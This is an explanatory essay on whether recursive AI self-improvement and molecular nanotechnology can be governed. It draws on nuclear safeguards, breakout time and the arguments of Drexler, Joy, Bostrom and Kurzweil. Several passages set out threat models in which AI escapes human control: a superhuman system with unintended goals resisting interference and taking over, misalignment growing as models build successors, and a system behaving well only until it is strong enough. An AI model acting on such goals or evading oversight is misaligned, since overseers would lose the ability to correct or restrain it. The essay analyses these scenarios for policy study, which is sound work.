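# Can recursive self-improvement and molecular nanotechnology be governed?

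## What the two technologies are, and what controlling them would require

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system builds a better AI system, which in turn builds a better one. Molecular nanotechnology (MNT) is a proposed way of making products with machines that place atoms or molecules in chosen positions. Writers on technological risk often discuss the two together because each involves a tool that could help make its own successor or copy, and might therefore advance or spread faster than governments can respond. RSI may also hasten MNT. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists atom-by-atom manufacturing among the technologies that a sudden acceleration of AI could bring forward by years or decades.

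Recursive self-improvement is closer than MNT. AI systems already speed up AI research by writing most of the code at the companies that build them, although Chan and colleagues judge that the gains are not yet large enough to cause runaway progress. Nobody has built the kind of general-purpose machine MNT requires, and scientists still dispute whether anybody could.

### Recursive self-improvement

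*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1966), is the classic statement of the idea. Most later writers date the paper to 1965. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to outstrip people and eventually take control, and to an earlier version by Good in 1959.

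Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good's argument depends heavily on a step he left implicit. The design process must repeat, with each system making a successor that is better than itself at making successors. Good's premises don't determine how large each improvement will be or how long each round will take, so they are consistent with shrinking gains as well as with an explosion. Good also called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

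Ord uses the term RSI very broadly. It applies whether people still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, whether a system rewrites its own files or builds a new system from scratch, and whether the gains grow explosively or soon taper off. "Intelligence explosion" is a narrower term. Chan and colleagues use it to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They worry most about acceleration through software, because a company can use an improved system to develop the next one almost immediately, whereas better hardware takes time to manufacture and may require new factories.

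A ban on RSI in Ord's sense would outlaw work that AI companies do every day, while a ban on the intelligence explosions that RSI might produce would forbid an outcome that regulators might recognise only once it had begun. Any workable restriction has to fall between the two, and Ord lists several candidates: careful monitoring, a requirement to keep meaningful human control, a limit on capability gains per month, enforced pauses at set levels of capability, and bans on certain approaches to RSI.

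### Molecular nanotechnology

In a 1959 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman asked what people could make if they could arrange atoms one by one. He had no clear idea how to build or use the tiny machines he imagined, according to The New Atlantis' *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, but he called manipulating matter on that scale "a development which I think cannot be avoided". The American engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*.

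Drexler's book centres on the assembler, a molecular machine that builds structures by guiding chemical reactions. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces his description of one. It looks like a box supporting a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a tape, whose instructions trigger the arm's movements and tool changes. Conveyors bring in molecules, some for energy and others for building material. The arm moves each piece into place, and a chemical reaction bonds it to the growing structure on contact. To argue that assemblers could work quickly, Drexler pointed to biology, where a fast enzyme can process almost a million molecules a second even without a conveyor.

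In ordinary chemistry, a chemist mixes substances in solution and relies on the molecules to collide in the right way. An assembler would instead hold the reacting parts and, where necessary, push them together, supplying the energy by mechanical force, a process called mechanosynthesis. Zyvex Labs, a company that took up the programme, describes the goal as a machine that positions nearly every atom where its designer wants it and works from a generic feedstock such as methanol. As Freitas and Merkle note, Drexler himself wrote that assemblers would not be able to build everything that could exist.

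An assembler might, however, be able to build another assembler, and this possibility is why a proposal about manufacturing raised a problem of control. In a passage published by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who worked on Drexler's designs, argues that self-replicating systems need their own regulation, while devices that cannot copy themselves "pose no extraordinary problems".

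None of this applies to the nanotechnology now on sale. Sunscreens with very fine titanium dioxide, fabrics treated with silver particles and plastics stiffened with carbon nanotubes get their properties from structures measured in billionths of a metre. But manufacturers make them by bulk processes that yield particles of roughly the right size, without placing individual atoms. The Foresight Institute describes such methods as handling "atoms in unruly herds". These materials cannot build anything, though they may be toxic, which is a matter for chemical regulation.

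### How a traditional control regime works

A control regime is the set of rules, inspections and penalties that one or more countries use to restrict a technology. The most developed example is nuclear safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and open their civilian nuclear industries to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who check that nobody is diverting material to bombs.

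Physics makes nuclear weapons control manageable. A nuclear explosive needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium (uranium in which the isotope uranium-235 makes up at least 20 per cent). Neither occurs naturally in usable form, and producing them has usually taken reactors, reprocessing plants or enrichment plants, which are expensive and hard to hide. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on counting scarce material at a known list of sites.

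The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement aims for "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and for deterrence through the risk of early detection (quoted in Cochran 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). In 1977, an advisory group of technical experts proposed numerical values for these terms as provisional guidelines for planning inspections.

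A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material that could be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency also estimates a conversion time, the time a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal bomb parts. It assumes the worst case, in which the state already has the workshops, has rehearsed with dummy components, and has built and tested everything else in the device. The agency uses these times to set timeliness goals, which govern how often inspectors must check the material. The goals below come from the glossary's 2001 edition and apply to states where the IAEA had not yet ruled out undeclared nuclear activity.

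| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium; 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds such as oxides | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

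The agency has since moved from applying one timetable everywhere to planning for each state as a whole (Larrimore, 2012, *Timely Detection Under the State-level Concept*). In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA accordingly defines detection time in terms of an "acquisition path", the sequence of steps by which a particular state could obtain one significant quantity.

Inspectors compare a plant's accounts with their own measurements, fit seals and cameras, and take swabs to find stray particles of enriched uranium. They accept some error. In the IAEA's 2001 figures for the statistical sampling used to check the accounts, a "high" probability of detection was 90 per cent, a "low" one was 20 per cent, and the chance of a false alarm was usually 5 per cent or less.

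The regime has weaknesses even when applied to nuclear material. Cochran finds the shortest conversion time realistic because he estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A one-month detection goal is therefore too long to catch such a conversion before it finishes. He also considers a month too short for diplomacy, since the agency's staff must report to its Board of Governors, and the Board to the UN Security Council, before anyone applies pressure. He would also cut the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight.

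Technical progress has also made enrichment plants smaller and harder to detect. Marvin Miller, a safeguards specialist quoted by Cochran, calculated that a centrifuge plant able to produce 25 kilograms of 90 per cent enriched uranium a year would probably draw less than 100 kilowatts and cover about 500 square metres, roughly the area of two tennis courts. Older gaseous diffusion plants of the same capacity were far bigger and used much more power. But Miller also said that the swabs the agency introduced in the mid-1990s had dramatically improved its ability to catch illicit enrichment inside declared plants.

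The agency does not always meet its own targets. FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, reports that in 2000, when 276 facilities had plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the agency fully attained its quantity goal in 88 per cent of cases and its timeliness goals at 85 per cent of facilities. States also accept different terms. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty open only selected facilities, under voluntary offers, and India, Israel and Pakistan accept inspection only of specified items. The system is strictest for countries without nuclear weapons. A regime for RSI would be harder to agree on, because it would have to bind the countries and companies already in the lead.

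### Breakout time and four questions

Miller used "breakout" to describe a state that stops pretending to comply, takes over a safeguarded enrichment plant and reconfigures it to make weapons-grade uranium. A centrifuge plant can settle into its new mode of production within hours, but a diffusion plant takes months. More generally, breakout time is the time a violator needs to get from the first breach to a result that nobody can undo. For a bomb programme, that result is a usable weapon. For RSI, it might be an AI system that its makers can no longer restrain, or a lead that rivals can no longer close. For MNT, it might be a population of replicating machines too large to destroy.

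A regime can stop a breach in progress only if

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time.

The agency's own numbers fail this condition for a state that already holds a significant quantity of plutonium metal and has made every other preparation, because a month is longer than ten days. Safeguards are still useful in that case because they may expose the earlier preparations, and a government that expects exposure may never begin.

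The IAEA's stated aim thus contains four separate requirements, and one can put each of them as a question to any proposed regime.

1. Can the authorities define the forbidden thing?
2. Can inspectors see a breach?
3. Can a response arrive before the breakout time has run out?
4. Will the likely penalty deter those able to break the rule?

The nuclear regime can define what it controls in kilograms of fissile material. For MNT, a possible dividing line is Merkle's distinction between machines that copy themselves and machines that do not. RSI has no agreed unit. Chan and colleagues want companies to report the share of research that AI systems carry out and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient, but neither indicator has a threshold as natural as the amount of fissile metal in a bomb.

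Detecting a breach depends on what evidence the activity leaves for outsiders to find. Plutonium, for example, is radioactive and must be stored somewhere. Much of the evidence about automated AI research exists only inside the companies doing it. A molecular assembler, if one ever worked, would be far smaller than a grain of dust.

Slow institutions can keep up with a technology that develops slowly. Chan and colleagues expect progress during an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, and conclude that governments would have to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence came in. Such preparation shortens the second term of the inequality but not the first.

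Deterrence requires that someone be able to punish the violator afterwards. A state that builds its first nuclear bomb is still exposed to sanctions and to much larger arsenals. If a state or company won a decisive advantage through RSI or MNT, there might be no one able to punish it, and the threat of a penalty would then do little to deter it.

### Three meanings of "beyond control"

People who say a technology can't be controlled may mean that a ban would fail, because someone would build it anyway. They may instead mean that safe management would fail, because accidents or misuse would eventually cause disaster even if the technology were legal and supervised. Or they may mean both.

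The claims call for different evidence and lead to different policies. Hidden laboratories and determined rivals are evidence that a ban would fail, but they are little evidence about whether a licensed laboratory could work safely. If only a ban would fail, it makes sense to permit the technology and regulate it, perhaps with limits on its pace. If only management would fail, there is a strong case for relinquishment, a deliberate decision not to develop the technology or its dangerous parts. If both would fail, governments can at best delay the technology and prepare defences.

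The Foresight Institute's text on nanotechnology concedes that someone will eventually escape regulation and arms control and use molecular manufacturing to make new weapons. It still recommends regulation, mainly to delay that day until protective systems exist. A reader could accept the concession and still deny that the technology is beyond control in the third sense.

With AI, "control" can also refer to either the technology or the machine. Chan and colleagues use "loss of control" in the second sense, warning that people might no longer be able to oversee or restrain highly capable AI systems. Good's condition about docility also concerned control of the machine. If no one can meet that condition, such systems cannot be managed safely, but a ban might still work, because people don't need to be able to supervise a machine to agree not to build it.

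## The case that they are beyond control

Writers who think RSI and MNT would escape control mostly start by contrasting them with nuclear weapons, which require rare material and large plants. A molecular replicator would be microscopic and made of common elements, AI software weighs nothing, and either might do irreversible harm before anyone could respond. From this, Drexler concluded that nobody could prevent the technologies, so responsible countries had to develop defences before anyone misused these technologies. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, concluded instead that nobody could build such defences in time, so people had to give up the technologies.

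### Drexler's case against suppression

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described two dangers from machines that can copy themselves. One was an accident in which artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything might blow about like pollen and destroy the biosphere within days, an outcome that became known as "gray goo". He expected replicators to beat living organisms because they would have better parts, as transistors had beaten vacuum tubes. The other danger was deliberate use by a state. Because assemblers would work with atoms, whose behaviour engineers already understand, weapons designers could finish their designs before the first assembler existed. The state that built it could then produce a decisive arsenal with unprecedented speed. Drexler expected recursive self-improvement to cause a similar jump in power, with effects that would be hard to anticipate.

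Drexler then considered ways of stopping the research. A treaty would have to set a limit, but biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, and so does ordinary computing to AI. Each step brings medical, military and economic benefits, so negotiators would have no natural place to stop. A treaty would also need inspection. Inspectors can limit a secret nuclear force because reactors and weapons systems are fairly large, but he saw no way for them to be sure that some laboratory, or eventually "some hacker in a basement", was not close to a breakthrough. Real verification would require each side to keep experts in the other's laboratories constantly, and two countries able to accept that could almost as easily develop the technology together.

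Drexler thought using force was no better. One power would have to conquer and occupy rivals armed with nuclear weapons, then refrain from the research itself and watch the whole world indefinitely. If its vigilance ever failed, the threat would emerge in a world that had also forbidden work on defences. He rejected an all-out race because the Soviet Union might respond by attacking while it still could. He also doubted that a balance of power could last when falling a day behind might be fatal.

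The remaining option was defence, and Drexler coined the term "active shield" for an automated or partly automated system that protects without threatening anyone. His example was a defence in space that fires only at massive flights of missiles. Its owner could not use it to attack or to blockade space, and its designers might make it unable to tell one side's missiles from the other's. Foreign inspectors could examine the key designs and components to confirm its limits. A shield against replicators would resemble an immune system. The Foresight Institute's text on nanotechnology describes "ecosystem protectors" and medical immune machines that engineers could adapt to fight new weapons, and calls building them by far the greatest challenge it discusses.

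The democracies would gain time for this work by keeping a comfortable lead, confining early assemblers to sealed laboratories and holding the details secret. Drexler welcomed pressure from activists to delay particular dangers, as long as they did not try to halt the whole field.

His argument that concealment would defeat verification is much stronger for a world that already has assemblers than for the years before anyone builds one. He rejected the race for a lead partly because the democracies probably could not make the breakthrough in perfect secrecy, since the work would involve too many people for too many years. A country secretly violating a ban would have the same problem, although a closed society might hide the work better. The programme that produced the first replicator might therefore be detected, even though a finished replicator would be invisible.

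### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy set out his view in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an April 2000 *Wired* essay on genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robots with artificial intelligence. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) reports that Joy saw the potential to self-replicate as new in all three. Unlike guns, an engineered virus or a replicating machine could go on multiplying after its maker had lost control of it, so a single mistake or malicious release might be enough.

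Joy also expected the new technologies to require neither large facilities nor rare raw materials, so knowledge would be the only scarce ingredient. Governments would then have no material like plutonium to seize, and they can't make people forget a published method. Joy therefore proposed restricting the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy wanted countries to verify this restraint, drawing on their experience with biological weapons, and he wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations. (The inventor Ray Kurzweil later proposed a narrower, "fine-grained" relinquishment.) But if a violator needs only knowledge, inspectors have no scarce material to count. Joy's regime would then depend heavily on the conscience of everyone with that knowledge, and one dissenter could defeat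 it.

Hughes, a sociologist, shares Joy's fear of catastrophe but calls relinquishment "quixotic". He argues that governments have never found it politically feasible to ban a whole technology that also has valuable peaceful uses, which is why the nuclear regime permits power stations. He adds that a complete ban on handling smallpox, anthrax and Ebola would hinder work on vaccines against them, and that people may need new technologies to survive natural dangers such as pandemics and asteroid impacts.

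### Whether defences would be worse than the threat

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle argue that a ban would make the world more dangerous. They expect that attempts to block the research will fail, and that they will mainly slow the responsible groups that would otherwise have developed defences. The people who ignored the ban would then have weapons while nobody had countermeasures. The argument needs both premises. Freitas and Merkle concede that a completely effective ban might in theory avoid the danger, and a ban that slowed attackers and defenders equally would at least gain time.

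For historical support they quote the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who notes that Britain barred private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875 and that German missiles fell on London in the Second World War. This is weak evidence, because the missiles came from a state programme some seventy years later and the ban on private experiments left the British government free to run its own. Hughes's example of vaccines supports the second premise better, since defensive vaccine research uses the same dangerous material as an attack.

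Joy objected that the defences would themselves be dangerous. In his *Wired* essay he compared Drexler's shield to an immune system that might develop an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere it was meant to protect. In an analysis published later in 2000, Freitas concluded that countermeasures against replicators were feasible but would take great effort. Joy replied that such a shield appeared "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it". A shield would have to be present wherever a replicator might appear and act without waiting for permission. If it also had to replicate to keep up, it would have the same property that makes replicators most dangerous.

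Freitas and Merkle answer that without defensive systems, any offensive system somebody deploys will achieve its purpose. They also quote Joy's remark in late 2003 that the technologies "won't stop themselves", so people should give "the good guys a head start", which is close to Drexler's position. Their answer shows that having no shield would be dangerous if a ban failed, but not that a shield would be safe. Drexler's idea of a system that nobody can aim addresses misuse by the owner but not malfunction, and a machine that ignores its owner's daily commands may be harder to stop when it goes wrong. A 2004 Nanotechnology Now article made this complaint, describing active shields as weapons of mass destruction controlled by non-human intelligences and vulnerable to computer error or malice.

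Freitas and Merkle would ban machines that forage and replicate on their own in the environment, but permit safer kinds of molecular manufacturing under supervision. This is in tension with their premise that bans on research fail, since some people would ignore a narrow ban too. But a narrow ban hardly restricts legitimate builders, so fewer of them have a reason to break it, and defences would have fewer violators to deal with.

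### Superhuman AI and the lack of a second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reach Joy's conclusion about AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI with methods like today's, everyone will die.

Engineers train an AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than by programming its goals directly, and nobody can yet read its goals from those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect these goals to differ from the ones the engineers wanted. They compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar, a source of energy, only for people to invent sweeteners that supply none. They argue that a superhuman system with unintended goals would have reason to stop people from interfering and would want resources that people need to live. They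 expect it would win that conflict because it would be better than people at planning and invention.

Engineers in other fields learn from failure. After a bridge falls, investigators find the cause, and the next bridge is stronger. AI researchers can work this way only with systems too weak to take over. At some point they must apply their methods to a system that is strong enough, and if the methods fail then, nobody will be able to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to launching a space probe, which nobody can repair once it is out of reach, and to running a nuclear reactor, which can go out of control faster than its operators can respond. They also compare it to computer security, where an intelligent opponent looks for the one flaw that testers missed.

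Drexler had been much more hopeful about testing, arguing that people could reach reliable designs without being reliably good designers, provided they were "good at testing, good at tinkering, and good at being patient". Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in effect, that nobody can safely run the test that matters. Which side is right depends largely on how closely the last harmless system resembles the first dangerous one. If capabilities rise gradually, researchers can learn from failures in weaker systems what to expect from stronger ones. Tests would be far less informative if capabilities jumped, or if a system behaved well only until it was strong enough to do otherwise.

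Recursive self-improvement makes the pessimistic case more plausible, because it could widen the gap between one tested generation and the next while AI systems took over the design work. The AI company Anthropic warns that the rare cases of misalignment in today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors, until people lose control of them (quoted in Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Council on Foreign Relations).

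Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless believe a ban could work. Building superhuman AI with current methods takes many specialised chips, which governments could locate and monitor. Colleagues at their institute have drafted a treaty based on this approach.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

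To show what a black ball might be like, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government that knew this in the 1930s might have closed the physics departments, but the excluded students would have wondered why, and some would have guessed. It might have confiscated glass, but fragments would have remained everywhere. Extortionists, nihilists and people who simply wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. The actual world escaped this only because fissile material is, by luck, hard to produce.

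The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to prevent individuals or small groups from committing acts that almost everyone condemns.
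- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

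He distinguishes four types of vulnerability. The last column below gives cases that would fit his definitions, though they are not his own examples.

| Type | Route to devastation | Bostrom's illustration | Possible case in MNT or RSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs from glass, metal and a battery | A hobbyist releases a replicator that lives in the wild |
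| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating | A nuclear war that whoever strikes first would survive | A state with the first assemblers attacks before its rivals catch up |
| 2b | A great many actors each do slight damage that adds up | Much more severe global warming | Many firms each hand a little more control to AI systems |
| 0 | A hidden risk defeats even cautious, well-coordinated developers | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | All leading developers agree that an AI system is safe, and they are wrong |

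A race towards RSI could also fall under Type 2a without anyone intending harm. Bostrom imagines that the scientists building the first atomic bomb had calculated a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but they would also have feared that Germany would not, and so might have gone ahead.

Bostrom finds most remedies inadequate. Stopping all technological development would, in his view, itself be a catastrophe. Giving up selected lines of research can help, and he recommends slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. The order of arrival would matter even if every possible technology were bound to arrive eventually, as his "technological completion conjecture" roughly holds. But if protection remains much harder to develop than destruction, this approach would only gain time.

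Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the group of people with destructive motives, would cut Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Suppose that the number of such people needed to cause devastation could be anything from one upwards, with each tenfold range equally likely. If one person in a million belongs to the residual, a world of 8 billion contains 8,000 of them. Halving that number lowers the chance that the group is large enough by log 2 ÷ log 8,000, or about 8 per cent. If the technology were so destructive that one person would suffice, cutting the group from 8,000 to 4,000 would not reduce the risk.

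Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive black balls would require two new powers. One is preventive policing good enough to intercept anybody who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. In his most extreme illustration, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software analyses the recordings as they arrive and refers suspicious activity to human officers, who can send police or a drone. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. In some scenarios it would have to be in place before the dangerous invention existed.

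Policing within countries would not restrain the governments themselves, so control would also require global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they have strong reasons to defect or refuse to join.

The obvious objection is that such powers could themselves cause a catastrophe. In 1986, Drexler described how a state with advanced technology could fill the environment with tiny surveillance devices and use AI to listen to everybody. If machines also did all the work, an oppressive state would no longer need its people and might eliminate them. A world government would make this worse by leaving no independent country to resist it or take in refugees. According to the Foresight Institute's text, "the watchers themselves often aren't very well watched". The economist Robin Hanson also raised the downsides of relying too heavily on governance, and in *Vulnerable world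 hypothesis* (2018) he doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom suggests.

Bostrom accepts that the potential downsides of these powers are "very serious". He says little about them because he considers them well known, but he asks readers to weigh them before reaching any overall judgement. He argues that a catastrophe well short of human extinction could be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections. He thinks even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. His Panopticon includes some protections, such as automatic blurring of intimate images and close monitoring of the officers.

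This reply holds only if the surveillance is necessary, and nobody may be able to establish that before the black ball appears. Governments could cite the danger without proving it. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe also includes the permanent ruin of humanity's future, so a lasting world tyranny might qualify. The choice would then be between two risks of catastrophe, and his paper does not estimate either.

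### The argument in four premises

One can reconstruct the argument behind these positions as follows.

1. **Spread of knowledge.** Many people will learn how to build the technology, and they will need little else that is scarce.
2. **Low visibility.** Outsiders will be unable to tell reliably who is building it.
3. **Speed.** A violator will reach an irreversible result before anyone can respond.
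4. **Incentive to defect.** Each party will gain by continuing while the others stop.

If all four are true, a ban is unlikely to hold, and a response to a breach will probably come too late. The technology might still be controllable, because defences or safe designs could be ready beforehand. Drexler hoped they would be. Joy did not, but he thought relinquishment was possible. Yudkowsky and Soares see no prospect of a safe design with present methods, but they think the hardware for AI is visible enough for a ban. The conclusion that the technology is beyond all control combines Drexler's argument against bans with Joy's argument against defences, and neither man accepted both.

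All the premises also assume that society will adapt too slowly. *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid's (2001) reply to Joy, warned that tunnel vision in technological prophecy makes a future driven by technology seem unavoidable.

Later evidence on the spread of knowledge differs for the two technologies. Four decades after *Engines of Creation*, nobody has a working assembler, so there is no proven design to leak. If one did appear, it might spread the way knowledge of how to write computer viruses has. Freitas and Merkle cite a journalist's visit to an Austrian programmer who in 2003 had put a free virus generator online. The user answered a few questions about what the virus should do, and the program produced a finished three-kilobyte file, so people with almost no skill could use an expert's knowledge.

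Developers of advanced AI need knowledge and enormous amounts of compute, and both are scarce. Goldstein points out that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the manufacture of advanced chips, and he considers a pause unenforceable without control of that supply chain. Needing that control makes enforcement difficult, but the supply chain also gives regulators the kind of physical bottleneck that Joy expected the new technologies to lack.

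Anthropic supports the point about low visibility. According to Goldstein, the company considers training runs (the computations that produce a model) "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and notes that their inputs have many ordinary uses. The history of biological weapons is also discouraging. Hughes recounts that the Soviet Union and several other countries secretly expanded their programmes after signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. But the treaty had no inspection system, so the episode shows how easily states cheat when nobody checks and is weaker evidence of what inspectors would have found.

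The evidence on speed is mixed. For MNT, Hughes cites Freitas's estimate that replicators could consume the Earth's biomass in about a week, but also his analysis that they would probably starve, burn themselves up or grow slowly enough for people to respond. By 2004 Drexler had decided that molecular manufacturing did not need free-living replicators, and that weapons were the greater concern. These arguments weaken the fear of an accident more than the fear that a state might suddenly produce a large arsenal.

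For RSI, Goldstein cites Anthropic's figures from June 2026 that AI models write 80 per cent of the company's code and that the length of the tasks they can reliably complete alone has doubled roughly every four months. These figures show fast progress, but not that a model can design its successor without people. Goldstein goes much further, predicting without evidence that the time between innovations will shrink from months to seconds. He also misreports one of Anthropic's results. He writes that Claude, its AI model, could run its own code 52 times faster than eleven months earlier, but the figure is how much Claude sped up a piece of training code in one test.

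The incentive to break a treaty depends on what it forbids. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, whose analysis Freitas and Merkle reproduce, judged that gray goo has essentially no military or commercial value, though a blackmailer or reckless hobbyist might still want it. A government would give up very little by promising never to make it. AI that speeds up research, however, is valuable to almost every company and army. Anthropic calls the incentive to defect quietly from a pause "enormous", because whoever continued could inherit the lead. Yet Anthropic, itself a leading developer, also says that an effective slowdown would probably be good if other leading developers stopped under the same conditions and each could verify it. This suggests that some of the pressure to continue comes from distrust, which verification could reduce. Goldstein doubts that China would join a global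 pause and thinks one is unachievable without it, but he still prefers trying to prepare collectively to letting events take their course.

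## The case that they can be governed

Writers who think governments can manage RSI and MNT generally argue that only a small part of each technology is dangerous, and that a rule can forbid that part and leave the rest alone. For MNT, that part is usually a machine that can copy itself outdoors, and for RSI it is usually AI research that people have stopped directing. Honest developers would have little reason to break such a rule, but it helps inspectors only if they can tell whether a project breaks it.

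### Fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil had helped alert Joy to the dangers of self-replicating technology, and he defended Joy against critics who thought such machines impossible. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) disagreed with Joy about how much people should give up. He argued that nobody could abandon nanotechnology as a whole, because it results from a general trend towards smaller devices and many separate projects pursue it for different reasons. Abandoning broad fields would also mean cancelling treatments for cancer and other diseases. Like Freitas and Merkle, he expected a broad ban to leave the expertise to the least responsible people.

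Kurzweil instead proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up particular designs. His main example was the Foresight Institute's ethical guideline that nanotechnologists should not develop physical entities that can replicate in a natural environment. That wording would still allow a machine that could copy itself only inside a factory, using a feedstock that does not occur in nature.

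Kurzweil also suggested banning artificial replicators that contain their own code. A bacterium carries its whole design in its DNA, so its descendants can keep dividing without help. Under Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", a replicator must get its code from a secure central server, and it cannot make more copies once the server stops sending. Living cells cannot work this way, so nanotechnology could be safer than biotechnology in this respect. Kurzweil thought engineers might eventually replace the DNA in cells with devices that receive their code from outside. He also thought nanotechnology could be more dangerous in other respects, because its machines could be stronger and more intelligent than anything made of protein.

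The broadcast architecture protects well against accidents. An escaped machine would have no instructions to follow, and since machines would not pass instructions to their copies, copying errors could not build up over generations. The architecture offers much less protection against malice. A designer who wanted a free-living weapon could store the instructions on board, and anyone who captured the server could command every machine that received its instructions.

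Kurzweil therefore also wanted regulators, "immune" responses designed for each technology, and computer-assisted police surveillance, which he admitted would be hard to balance with privacy. His proposal still needs the kinds of shield and surveillance that Joy and others feared, though it should leave those defenses with fewer cases to handle.

Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that such a system could work. Many people had expected viruses to destroy computer networks, but he estimated, without giving a source, that defences had kept the damage below 0.1 per cent of the benefit people got from computers. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and answered that this makes people more willing to release them and society more relaxed about stopping them, so a lethal replicator would meet a much stronger response. His argument about motives is plausible,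 but the defenders against computer viruses learned from a long series of attacks that their victims survived, and defenders might not get as much practice against a lethal replicator.

Kurzweil quoted Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, arguing that society can't keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, because each field depends on the others. Kurzweil agreed that benefits and risks are deeply entangled. This concession is awkward for his own proposal, which can work only if particular designs are less entangled than whole fields. That is probably true of free-living replicators. Cancer research needs chemistry and computing, but it is hard to think of a treatment that needs a machine able to replicate in the wild.

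### Prohibition, military secrecy or modest regulation

In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, Reynolds (2003) compared three policies for the whole field: prohibition, restriction to the military, and modest regulation combined with vigorous civilian research. He wanted the debate to start while MNT barely existed, because he had learned from the argument over cloning that careful thought is harder once a technology is nearly feasible and tempers have risen.

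Military secrecy might keep designs away from hobbyists, but it would also hide mistakes from outside scientists and give the technology to the organisations with most reason to build an arsenal. Kurzweil predicted, in a magazine article quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Fine-grained relinquishment of nanotechnology*, that restrictive regulation or "dark government programs", together with underground work, would probably let the dangerous applications dominate.

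Early biotechnology offers a precedent for modest regulation. In 1974, leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on precautions that were stricter for experiments likely to be more hazardous. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines for the laboratories it funded, and relaxed them as scientists gained experience.

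For nanotechnology, Reynolds considered limits on access, export controls, professional ethics and inherent safety. The broadcast architecture is an example of inherent safety, because the limit is part of the machine's design. He also listed three ways in which strict regulation can defeat its purpose:

- Overregulation can produce underregulation. If a rule is so severe that officials hesitate to apply it, they may end up regulating very little.
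- Strict rules for new risks can increase total risk, because people go on using older products that may be more dangerous.
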